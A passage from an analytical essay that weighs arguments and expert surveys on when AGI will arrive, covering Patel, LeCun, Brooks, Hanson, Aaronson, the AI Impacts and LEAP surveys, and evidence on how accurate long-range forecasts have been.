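In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) cites the industry that has grown up to sell AI companies practice environments, in which models learn to use a web browser or a spreadsheet. He argues that this spending would be pointless if models were about to learn such skills on the job. One reply is that it's cheaper to teach a common skill once than to have every copy of a model learn it separately. Patel accepts this for browsers but not for most work, which depends on knowledge specific to one workplace. His example is a biologist who has to tell whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. A company could train a model for that task, but it would need another training run for the next small task in the same laboratory.

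He also rejected the idea that AI companies could skip the problem by automating AI research first. People had been looking for the right learning algorithm for most of a century, and he called it "super implausible" that an automated researcher that lacked a child's ability to learn would find it.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) writes that early in 2026 he would have put superintelligence "at least the better part of a decade" away. By November he thought AI might match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and then overtake experts in every field by 2030.

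Progress in mathematics did the most to change Patel's mind. In 2023 language models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, in 2025 one reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in autumn 2026 an OpenAI system solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that such systems can prove results but have not shown much ability to ask deep questions or open new fields. Patel thinks this matters less in AI research, where a company mainly wants a method for training a better model and can test whether it has one. He also points to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It combined ideas that were already known, and an AI researcher he knows argues that it could have been invented two years earlier. A system that kept combining known ideas might find many similar inventions.

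Patel still says that present systems are worse than people at almost everything, and that a model able to solve a Millennium Prize problem "can’t be my video editor". But he now expects their shortcomings to be fixed sooner. In the two-route model, the rate for finding a new method has jumped because he expects present systems to find it.

Patel's argument is weakest where it moves from mathematics to AI research. A critic, Cindy Wu, told him that most of the work in building AGI lies in defining measures of progress that a system can't cheat. Patel replied that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. AI companies have improved text prediction for years, yet by Patel's own account their models still cannot learn a job. Learning an unfamiliar video game is closer to that missing ability, so it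 is a better test of his argument.

His revision matters a great deal for plans that run to 2030 but very little for those that run to 2100, because someone who expected AGI within two decades already gave it a high probability of arriving by then.

Many others changed their minds about near dates in the same period. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes a turn towards scepticism in 2025 and a sudden return of short timelines in early 2026, while AI kept getting a little more useful every month. If confidence in present methods falls from 50% to 20% and then recovers, the five-year forecast almost halves before recovering, but the 75-year forecast should only drop from 84% to 74% before it does the same.

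### Does the chance fall after 2030?

In June 2025 Patel gave a reason why someone who loses confidence that AGI will arrive by a near date should also lose some confidence that it will arrive by a later one. The computing power used to train the largest systems had been growing more than fourfold a year. At fourfold a year it grows a thousandfold in five years, and chip factories, power stations and the world's income can't keep up for long. After about 2030, he argued, progress will have to come mostly from better algorithms, and researchers will already have found the easy improvements. So "the yearly probability of AGI craters", and if AGI doesn't arrive this decade, the world might look fairly normal into the 2030s or even the 2040s.

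To include this in the two-route model, suppose that after five years the rate for present methods drops from 15% to 2%. Starting again from even odds, the 25-year figure falls from 64% to 50%, but the 75-year figure falls only from 84% to 78%. If the slowdown also cuts the rate for finding a new method from 1.5% to 0.5%, the 25-year figure is 42% and the 75-year figure is 61%. Whether Patel's argument matters for the century therefore depends on how much the search for new methods relies on ever more computing. It may rely on it a good deal, because researchers test ideas by training models.

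Several writers share his premise that growth in computing has driven much of the progress. According to Noahpinion's summary, Ramez Naam argues that faster progress will need exponentially more computing and money, and the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each unit of progress has cost more than the last. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's task-length measurements, makes a similar argument over a shorter period. It attributes the recent pace partly to a one-off gain from spending more on reinforcement learning, and expects a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once that spending is a sizeable share of the total.

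The evidence from Anthropic points the other way, at least for now. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and still found the faster pace in October 2026. METR's best guess is that about 80% of the speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. Hiring, new data or a breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR did not think these could explain why it had lasted. thezvi reports that Kokotajlo had put the chance of benchmark trends speeding up this much at only about 4%.

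In the passage that Noahpinion quotes, METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but Anthropic's compute was still growing. So progress can speed up without faster growth in compute, but nobody has seen what happens when compute stops growing. Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% from the public report. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much. He also noted METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

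Greenblatt raises a different objection in his reply to Patel. He estimates that a human brain performs perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and he expected AI companies to use over three thousand times as many, 10²⁷, in a single training run before long. If somebody found a method that learned as efficiently as a person and used a similar amount of computation, the hardware would already be more than sufficient, and it would hardly matter if growth stopped in 2030. This should trouble anyone who, like Patel, thinks the missing piece is a way of learning. But the objection depends on a low estimate of the brain's computation. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use a figure of at least 10²⁰ operations a second, which comes to about 10²⁹ over thirty years of life. A training run of 10²⁷ would fall far short of that.

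Patel's prediction that the yearly chance of AGI "craters" once growth in computing ends is probably too strong for the century as a whole. Researchers will still have the largest stock of computers ever built and seventy years to experiment with it. A moderate fall in the yearly chance is easier to defend, partly because years without AGI should lower the estimate anyway.

### Doubts about language models

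LeCun rejects the present method more completely than Patel did. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he calls large language models a dead end and has founded a company, AMI, to build "world models" instead. These are meant to learn how the physical world works, whereas language models learn from text.

One of LeCun's arguments compares the amount of data a language model trains on with the amount a young child sees. According to Kiến Thức's Vietnamese article *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người*, a typical large model trains on about 20 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, which take up 60 terabytes at roughly three bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for some 16,000 hours and, if the eyes send the brain two megabytes a second, has taken in around 100 terabytes. From this the child learns about space, physical regularities, and cause and effect,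 which LeCun thinks language models largely miss.

Since the two totals are of similar size, the comparison can't show that language models have too little data, so the claim has to be about the kind of data. Even so, a byte of vision is hard to compare with a byte of text, because most of what the eyes see in one moment is almost the same as in the moment before. Children who are blind from birth also learn how objects behave, perhaps through touch and movement. That would fit LeCun's emphasis on interaction with the world but not his arithmetic about sight.

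If LeCun is entirely right about language models, the probability that present methods are enough drops to zero in the two-route model, and the forecasts for AGI become 7% within five years, 31% within 25 and 68% within 75. AGI therefore remains more likely than not this century even if present methods are ruled out, provided the chance of finding another method stays at 1.5% a year. LeCun's argument gives no reason to lower that rate. If a child can learn so much from four years of looking and touching, a machine with the right method ought to manage it too. But his argument doesn't indicate when that method will be found, and his decision to start a company to build an alternative shows only that he thinks it is worth trying now.

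Marcus relies more on evidence from products. In an autumn 2025 essay for The New York Times, quoted in the newsletter Understanding AI, he argued that language models had always been prone to making errors and making things up, and that this might be why promised profits had not appeared. He cited an MIT study in which 95% of companies running AI pilot projects found little or no return. He recommended narrow tools like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes.

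The study is weaker evidence than its 95% figure makes it seem. According to Understanding AI, that figure applied to custom tools built for businesses, while pilots with general-purpose models such as ChatGPT led to successful use 40% of the time. This difference counts against an argument for specialised tools. Returns can also be slow because adoption is slow. Manufacturers first sold electric motors in the 1880s, but factories did not use them widely until the 1920s, because owners had to rearrange the whole building to benefit.

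Patel thinks people lean on this excuse too much. He argued in December 2025 that firms hire skilled strangers all the time and put them to work quickly, and that a machine with the same abilities would be easier to take on because it could read a company's files in minutes. He concludes that disappointing revenues do show that something is missing from the models. He may well be right, but the models could need a modest improvement in reliability or a whole new way of learning, and we can't tell which from company accounts. Marcus's evidence therefore supports doubt about the next few years but has little bearing on the 2070s.

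AI companies were calling 2025 the year of agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks by themselves, but Karpathy told Patel that October that he preferred "the decade of agents". His main complaint was that reinforcement learning judges a whole chain of reasoning by whether the final answer was right. A person who gets a sum wrong can look back and find the faulty line. Companies had been trying for several years to give models a similar ability, without much success. Karpathy expected a major change in algorithms in this area, and thought "three or four or five more" would be needed after that.

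That makes four to six major advances. Researchers would need to make one about every two years to fit them into ten years, which is fast but not absurd. Karpathy was confident about the outcome ("I think this will work") but objected to the schedule.

Two months later, Karpathy was astonished by new coding agents and wrote of a "magnitude 9 earthquake" in programming, as Twyman recounts in *Daily AI Report from D.C.* Agents can transform programming, where a computer can check much of the work, while several of the advances on Karpathy's list are still to come, so his reaction doesn't imply a new date for AGI.

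### Brooks and the driverless car

In *AGI Has Been Delayed*, Brooks started from a prediction by Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving car project, that driverless cars would join ordinary traffic gradually over 30 to 50 years. Brooks reasoned that a machine with human-level ability could certainly drive a car, and that driving is only a very small part of what people can do. AGI must therefore take at least as long as full self-driving, and probably much longer. When the writer Martin Ford asked 18 prominent people in AI for a date, the average was about 2099. Brooks said 2200, and in 2019 he wrote that he wished he had said 2300.

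If every AGI can drive, AGI can't arrive before machines can drive. But Urmson's 30 to 50 years may not be a forecast of when machines will be able to drive. A reader of Brooks's post quoted another interview in which Urmson expected small deployments within five years, then 30 to 50 years for them to spread. Brooks answered that these early services would run only in limited areas, and that Urmson still thought driving on any road was decades away. Even if Brooks is right about what Urmson meant, the forecast for cars isn't independent evidence about AGI. An AGI built in 2035 could drive in 2035, so anyone who says that full self-driving will take until 2050 has already assumed that AGI won't arrive first.

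Thirty to fifty years from 2019 is also only 2049 to 2069. Brooks adds the other two and a half centuries because he thinks human ability involves much more than driving. He may be right about that, but the number doesn't follow from the argument about cars. If 2300 is his median date and the yearly chance is constant, he would still have to give AGI about an 18% chance of arriving by 2100. Even one of the longest timelines from a prominent researcher is therefore far from certainty that AGI won't arrive this century.

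### Hanson's twenty-year question

The economist Robin Hanson reached a similar range by another method. In the early 2010s he asked AI researchers with about twenty years' experience what share of the distance to human ability their own subfield had covered in that time. Typical answers were 5 to 10%, and most of the researchers had noticed no acceleration. At those rates the whole distance would take two to four centuries, which was Hanson's estimate.

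The method has the advantage of asking people about a past they have seen for themselves. People tend to be enthusiastic when they forecast the future, and a researcher may know very little about AI as a whole. But nobody knows how to measure the distance to human ability, so a researcher who said "10%" in 2012 had to guess how far there was left to go.

The assumption that progress will continue in a straight line is even larger. If progress had been proportional to effort, and effort kept growing at Davidson's 11% a year, a field that had covered 10% of the distance in twenty years would need about 21 more years to cover the rest, and one that had covered 5% would need about 27. Hanson could fairly answer that his researchers saw no acceleration although effort was growing, which suggests that the problems were getting harder at about the same pace. His data were therefore compatible with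 a straight line, but they couldn't show that it would continue.

Hanson's rate did not hold in mathematics. At that rate, a subfield should have advanced by about 4 to 7% of the distance to human-level ability between 2012 and 2026. Instead, mathematical AI went from very limited tools to systems that solve problems specialists had failed to solve for decades. AI's ability to work with language has changed nearly as much. A single method also produced gains in many subfields at once, which would have been hard to foresee from a survey of separate subfields. Progress elsewhere has been slower, and some kinds of work, such as editing Patel's videos, may still have a long way to go. Hanson's estimate of two to four centuries could still prove right for the last and hardest abilities, but his rate has already proved wrong for the field in general.

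### Aaronson's thousands of years

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, has explained how he came to hold a very long timeline for AI and why he gave it up. On a podcast in 2009, he said that he knew of no principle that ruled out superhuman AI, but that for all he knew it might take thousands of years. His uncertainty, he said, "was in the exponent". In December 2023, he wrote in *On being wrong about AI* that he had been wrong not to take seriously the chance of a dramatic change within a decade or so.

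In his defence, Aaronson says that hardly anyone foresaw what neural networks would do from about 2012 onwards. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued with him on that podcast, expected somebody to discover a revolutionary key to AI, but much of the progress came from making networks bigger. Ray Kurzweil, the best-known person who did foresee it, gave such precise dates for other marvels that Aaronson could not believe he had a sound method. Even in hindsight, Aaronson knows of no principle from which he should have predicted it. In 2014 he did think that training a chatbot on all the text on the internet might work very well, but he assumed that the experts had some good reason for not trying.

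He thinks his mistake was to demand evidence from people who predicted a great change but not from people who predicted that things would stay much the same. He had thought of "perhaps thousands of years" as an admission of ignorance, but in practice he treated it as a forecast that nothing much would happen soon.

A small calculation supports him. Uncertainty in the exponent, taken literally, means giving a 25% probability to each of four tenfold ranges of waiting times: 1 to 10 years, 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000 and 1,000 to 10,000. Someone who believed this in 2009 should have put the chance of superhuman AI at 25% by 2019 and 50% by 2109. Without the first range, the chance by 2019 is zero, but the chance by 2109 is still a third. Someone this uncertain can't dismiss the possibility of superhuman AI within a hundred years, though such uncertainty doesn't favour an early date either.

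Misha Belkin, who works on the theory of machine learning, added an example of a doubt that covered every method and was still wrong. Around 2010, he wrote, researchers thought they understood learning theory reasonably well, and the theory suggested that no method could produce such progress in the foreseeable future. They had overestimated both their theory and the complexity of human intelligence. In the two-route model, their mistake was to set both rates close to zero.

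Superhuman AI of the kind Aaronson was discussing had not arrived by the end of November 2026, so his "thousands of years" is not strictly refuted, but it looks far less plausible than it did. In another comment on his post, Mark Srednicki said in 2023 that human-level AI was nowhere close. He proposed a benchmark in which a machine would have to find the elementary proof of the prime number theorem from elementary facts alone. According to Zvi's *AI #196*, Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a much deeper statement about prime numbers, by November 2026. Aaronson responded to that autumn's run of proofs, according to the same newsletter's summary, with one expletive repeated four times. In 2023 he had wondered whether to stop making predictions altogether, since people kept talking him into ones he later regretted.

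## What experts say about the century, and whether their answers agree

Unlike Patel, LeCun, Brooks and Aaronson, most AI researchers don't argue about AGI in public, so surveys are the only way to find out what they expect. AI Impacts has run four large ones. People can honestly cite them to support either early or late dates, because researchers give very different answers to questions that mean nearly the same thing.

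### The AI Impacts surveys

Katja Grace has led all four surveys, according to her *FAQ* on AI Impacts' methods. She contacts researchers who have recently published at leading AI venues. The first survey, in 2016, went to 1,634 authors from two machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The 2023 survey covered six venues, and 2,778 people replied, 15% of those contacted. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes both the 2023 survey and the 2022 one.

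Respondents estimated when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, meaning that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. They had to ignore tasks for which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and assume science would continue without major disruption. The question about full automation of labour applied almost the same standard to occupations.

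The first three rows of the table come from Grace and colleagues. The last comes from the Hungarian business site Portfolio's account of the fourth survey, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

| Survey | Respondents | Even odds of high-level machine intelligence | Even odds of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
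| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

Each of these dates is the year in which the average forecast reached 50%, not the answer of a typical respondent. In 2023 each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's pairs, then averaged the curves. Individual answers were spread very widely around that average. The 2023 average has a narrower margin of error than the 2022 one because more people took part, not because they agreed more closely.

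AI Impacts published the fourth survey in September 2026, 21 months after collecting the answers. It sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies (10%), and analysed 1,580 of them after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. According to Portfolio, the survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts draws names from. The answers also predate the changes in near-term forecasts in 2025 and 2026.

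### Sixty-nine years between two similar questions

An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do everything a surgeon does, better and for less money, can do the surgeon's job. Full automation should therefore be possible no later than high-level machine intelligence, but researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in 2023 put it 69 years later. The survey assigned questions at random, so the gap can't come from one group simply expecting faster progress than another.

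In 2023, the average respondent asked about high-level machine intelligence gave it a 10% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2047. Those figures fit a constant yearly rate of about 2.9%, which would give 89% by 2100. For full automation, the figures were 10% by 2037 and 50% by 2116, which fit a rate of about 0.75% and give 44% by 2100. The 89% is probably somewhat too high, because an average of many different curves tends to flatten out in later years. Even so, the same profession in the same month thought human-level machines either very likely this century or slightly less likely than not, depending on the question, which is a serious problem for a forecast about the century.

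Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap, but they mention some differences in the questions. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would not suffer a major disruption. That can explain only part of the gap. At a yearly rate of 0.75%, full automation has about a 16% chance by 2047, compared with 50% for high-level machine intelligence. For fear of disruption to explain the whole gap, respondents would have to see about a two-in-three chance of a disaster delaying AI past 2047.

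The order of the questions may matter more. Before people gave a date for full automation, they had to forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured a midwife or a roofer will probably be more cautious than someone who has only read the words "every task". It is hard to say whose forecast is better. The second person may have forgotten the hardest tasks, but the first may have been misled, as people often are when they multiply the probabilities of a long list of requirements, because each vivid example is another reason to expect full automation to take a long time.

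Respondents may also have thought about when employers would replace their staff, although the instructions said "Think feasibility, not adoption". Careful readers make this mistake too, including Sarma and colleagues, who describe the full-automation estimate as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

In the AI Impacts reanalysis *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Tom Adamczewski recommends pooling the answers to both questions, though he had only moderate confidence that this was an improvement. On his figures, the median expert gives the automation of all tasks or occupations a 20% chance by 2048, far below the 50% by 2047 that most people quote. Part of the difference comes from a change in the averaging method, in which he had very little confidence. Pooling two contradictory answers does not show which is right, and the result depends on how much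 weight each one gets.

AI Impacts also asked a version of Robin Hanson's question about how far each researcher's own area had come, and projected that pace forward in a straight line. The median projection in 2023 was 19 years, compared with Hanson's two to four centuries. Most respondents (60%) thought progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field, while 17% thought it had been slower. The contrast with Hanson's results must partly reflect developments in AI during the decade in between.

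### Naming a year or naming a probability

AI Impacts asked every question about dates in two forms. Half the respondents received three probabilities, 10%, 50% and 90%, and estimated how many years it would take to reach each. The other half received three periods, usually ten, twenty and fifty years, and estimated a probability for each.

In 2023, people asked to name years gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence within 17 years, while those asked to name probabilities gave even odds within 34. A consistent person would give the same forecast either way. People who named years also gave earlier forecasts in 2016 and 2022. The 2047 in the table combines the two 2023 groups. Perhaps people hesitate to put a probability as high as 50% on a date only twenty years away, but can readily name a date when given the 50%.

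This effect makes a forecast for the century less unreliable than one for the next few decades. If the chance each year is constant, a 50% chance within 17 years implies a 96% chance by 2100, and a 50% chance within 34 years implies 79%. The choice between tasks and occupations changes the 2100 figure by more than twice as much.

Wording can have far larger effects when people judge very small probabilities. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Ezra Karger and others in which college graduates estimated the risk that AI would destroy humanity. Those who first saw the odds of various rare events gave estimates that were lower than the others' by a factor of nearly a million.

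### The expert panel of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs LEAP, a panel of experts and superforecasters who answer new questions every month. The panel defines "expert" much more broadly than AI Impacts does. Only 63 of the 277 experts in one 2025 round were computer scientists, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). The rest worked in industry, in economics or at policy think tanks.

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about AGI. It defined AGI as an AI system on the market that can outperform 90% of the professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks they do, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. An AI that beat nearly every lawyer, accountant and programmer but was only as good as an average translator would not qualify. A footnote in the institute's *Experts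 and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* instead describes the standard as beating the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This version requires better performance, but not in every occupation.

The panellists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed, rather than directly forecasting whether it would exist. The experts' median probability was 80%. The panellists then forecast the year, assuming that the panel would reach this agreement. The experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median probability was also 80%, and their median year was 2047.

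This forecast gives even odds of AGI by 2050 only on the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100. Multiplying each probability by 80% gives the overall chance, which is 40% by 2050.

| Date | Chance by then, if the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| Before 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance passes 50% in about 2057, seven years later than the published median. This date is approximate because it combines the group's median answers to two questions, and it may not match any one panellist's views. The question about the year also hides the strongest doubts, because it asks panellists to assume that AGI will arrive. A panellist who gives AGI a 10% chance this century still has to name a year, and may well name an early one because they think that if AGI comes at all, it will come from current methods.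 That answer counts as much towards the median year as an answer from someone who expects AGI.

The remaining 20% covers the possibilities that AGI arrives after 2100, never arrives, or arrives but fails to convince the panel. Questions about what a panel will think can also cause confusion. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* presented panellists' predictions of how others would answer as if they were the probability of the event itself. Readers found the error, and the institute corrected the text. Someone can expect 30% of a panel to choose an outcome without giving that outcome a 30% chance.

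The panel's AGI is in most respects easier to build than high-level machine intelligence, since it needs no robots and can cost more than a human worker. Yet researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey in December 2024 gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2042, while the panel, which had seen another sixteen months of rapid progress, put even odds of AGI about fifteen years later. Some of the gap may be due to the different mix of professions and to AI Impacts' instruction to assume that nothing seriously disrupts science.

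### Doubts about the method and belief in the result

In March 2025, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey in which 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to yield AGI. Three months earlier, researchers surveyed by AI Impacts had given even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2042. Unless the two surveys reached very different people, many researchers must expect someone to find a better method within a couple of decades.

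But the two surveys questioned different people, so they cannot prove that individuals hold both opinions. A smaller poll can prove this. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 people who had written AI papers. The Romanian technology site Playtech reports the results in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

| Is a fundamental breakthrough needed for AGI? | Share |
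|---|---|
| Yes | 52.4% |
| Current methods might be enough | 26.2% |
| Current methods are enough | 19.4% |

| When will AGI arrive? | Share |
|---|---|
| It already exists | 22.3% |
| Within two years | 24.3% |
| In three to five years | 19.4% |
| It cannot be achieved | 3.9% |

The second table leaves out the people who gave later dates or no date. The first three rows add up to 68 people who thought AGI already existed or would exist within five years. In answer to another question, 54 of the 103 respondents said AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 19 people must have given both answers. They doubt the present method, but evidently expect the breakthrough very soon or think it has just happened.

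Cybernews used a loose definition of AGI, which helps explain why more than a fifth of respondents thought it had already arrived. A system only had to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks, including some outside its training, at least as well as a well-trained person. A system that fell short in a single office job would fail the Forecasting Research Institute's test but might meet this definition.

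The poll is also small, with 103 respondents. Even if the sample had been random, the 52.4% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The 3.9% who think AGI impossible are four people. The sample was not random, since nearly half the respondents were European, and people whose papers had not been peer-reviewed could take part. The 76% in the AAAI survey and the 52% here don't show that researchers gained faith in current methods over those nineteen months, because one question was about scaling and the other about breakthroughs. A researcher could easily think that AGI needs more than scale but less than a breakthrough.

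### How much weight the answers can bear

Between 79% and 90% of the people invited to each AI Impacts survey did not reply. If those who think AGI is near were more likely to take part, the forecast dates would be too early. Grace and colleagues paid participants and said little about the subject in the invitation, and when they checked, they found no such bias large enough to matter much. Only 7.6% of respondents in 2023 said they had thought extensively about when machines would become smarter than people. This makes such bias less likely, since few respondents can have been campaigners, but it also means that most of the forecasts came from people who had not thought extensively about the question.

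A large sample does not correct a bias caused by a question's wording. When many people guess the weight of an ox, the average can be good because some guess too high and others too low. If the wording pushes everyone in the same direction, the average shifts too, and ten thousand more respondents would only make the biased average more precise. Researchers also have little practice at forecasting, and their accuracy can be judged only from predictions whose dates have passed.

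The surveys cannot help anyone choose between 50% and 85% for the century, but they are more useful as evidence against very low estimates. Answers to the least favourable wording in 2023 still implied a chance of about 44% by 2100, and the fourth survey's estimate was a 50% chance of full automation by 2098. Someone who gives AGI a 5% chance this century may be right, but disagrees with the average researcher whichever question is used.

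Forecasts based on explicit models vary even more than personal judgements. Grace and colleagues list several, with medians from 2052, for a model based on the computing power of brains, to after 3000, for one based on the number of insights still needed. The personal judgements they list fall between 2031 and 2060, apart from the answers about full automation. These may be closer together because people weigh evidence the models omit, or because forecasters read one another's work.

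Sarma and colleagues defend the surveys on different grounds. They accept that wording can shift a date by ten to fifteen years, but they consider the movement towards earlier dates a robust signal. If AI Impacts repeats a question word for word, comparing one survey with the next should largely cancel out the effect of the wording.

This defence works well for the change between 2022 and 2023. The forecast dates for both questions moved earlier, by 13 and 48 years, and among people who named years for fixed probabilities, neither change was likely to be due to chance. Adding four new venues made little difference, since researchers from the original two held much the same opinions as the full sample. The shift is also larger than it looks from the dates. In 2024, researchers would have put even odds 45 years away, in 2069, if they had learned nothing after 2016 and kept expecting the same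 chance each year, but they put them only 18 years away.

The direction is less consistent over a longer period. Between 2016 and 2022, the date for high-level machine intelligence barely moved, while the date for full automation moved 28 years further into the future. When asked again about 18 specific tasks from the 2016 AI Impacts survey, researchers gave later dates for 15. Some of the 2016 respondents also answered a separate survey in 2019, and their combined date moved from 2062 to 2076, although *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) notes that the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant. The direction of the surveys up to 2022 therefore gave no good reason to expect the jump that came a year later.

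Sarma and colleagues give the signal extra weight because surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power all moved the same way. But these sources are not fully independent. ChatGPT appeared between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and survey respondents, Metaculus forecasters and the people who build the models all saw it. A shared overreaction to ChatGPT could explain why their forecasts moved together.

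The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the same people in 2025 and 2026, which avoids the problem of comparing different groups. It asked them to rate how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity counts as an eight. Over nine months the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most individuals hardly changed their ratings, though 15% raised theirs by more than a point and 11% lowered theirs by more than a point. The averages moved in the same direction as the surveys, but much less than the headlines about timelines in those months would suggest.

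Even if forecast dates reliably move earlier, that doesn't show how much further they will move. Between October 2023 and December 2024, researchers' forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved five years earlier, to 2042. At that rate, they would be giving the current year as their forecast in about 2028. But researchers who can foresee that their next forecast will be earlier should give the earlier date now. The past shift is evidence that AI progressed faster than they had expected, and they have already allowed for that surprise, well or badly, in their 2042 forecast.

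## How accurate forecasts ten or more years ahead have been

A forecast for 2050 or 2100 would deserve more trust if people had a good record of forecasting decades ahead. Many old forecasts have now passed their target dates, but it is hard to learn much from them.

### Why old forecasts teach so little

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser looked for studies that had checked forecasts at least ten years after people made them. His employer, Open Philanthropy, wanted to know how far it could rely on such forecasts when choosing grants. He found a few studies and commissioned another, but learned little from them.

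Many of the forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 was for "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and it is unclear whether a program that only played brilliant chess would count. Others are precise but hard to check. In 1980, forecasters expected 400 cities to have more than a million people by 2000. The researchers Muehlhauser commissioned had to guess whether this was right because their sources gave figures for other years.

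Most forecasters did not say how sure they were, so nobody can check their calibration. It is also hard to tell how difficult the predictions were without knowing what an ordinary educated person would have said at the time. A forecaster can get a perfect record by making only easy predictions, such as that the world will have more than five billion people in ten years.

Forecasters also had little reason to try hard because, as far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with the best-known long-range studies ever went back to check the forecasts. When one group proves more accurate than another, researchers usually can't say why, because they did not assign people to methods at random. A group that used computer models might have done well because of the models or because it recruited better forecasters.

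The last difficulty Muehlhauser raised is that skill at one kind of question may not carry over to another. Some of the best data are about questions like whether a party will still have its majority two elections from now, which is not much like asking whether a line of research will succeed in twenty years.

None of this supports the view that long-range forecasting is impossible. People who hold that view usually rely on a few famous failures, much as their opponents rely on successes.

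### A hundred predictions for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute published *The Year 2000*, one of the most respected books of professional futurism. It lists a hundred technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, describes how Richard Albright later asked eight experts to rate each prediction on a five-point scale. Based on their average ratings, about 45% had come true. The experts gave high marks to cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business, and the lowest to human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

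Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with "90-95 per cent of these estimates". This is ambiguous, but a second list in the book helps to clarify it. They called its 25 "less likely" innovations "even money bets, give or take a factor of five". Odds between one to five and five to one are probabilities between 17% and 83%, so they must have given each of the hundred innovations on the first list more than 83%.

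Kahn and Wiener wrote that they were not trying to predict any particular aspect of the future, and some of their items are so loosely worded that the experts disagreed about them. But even if the experts wrongly marked twenty predictions as failures, the true figure would be 65%, far below 83%. Muehlhauser is probably right that Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident.

### Twenty-five-year forecasts in world politics

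The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided several of these problems by asking precise questions, collecting probabilities and waiting for the outcomes. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports on forecasts he collected in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years.

Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Each time, they estimated how likely each of 21 possible new nuclear powers was to declare that it had nuclear weapons and back this up with a test explosion. In 1997 they also answered 40 questions about whether a country's borders would change or part of it would break away. Four of the 1988 group and eleven of the 1997 group specialised in nuclear weapons or their spread, and nine of the 1997 group specialised in border conflicts and secession. The others were well-educated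 generalists. Everyone spent about a minute on each country and had to answer in multiples of 10%, so anyone who thought a risk was 3% had to call it zero. Zeros made up 65% of all the answers.

Tetlock and colleagues scored the answers mainly with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A person who says 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

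The table compares the forecasters with a benchmark that uses the frequency of change later observed as its forecast for every country. This benchmark is hard to beat because nobody could have known that frequency in advance.

| Question | Share that changed | Benchmark | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
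| Nuclear status, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
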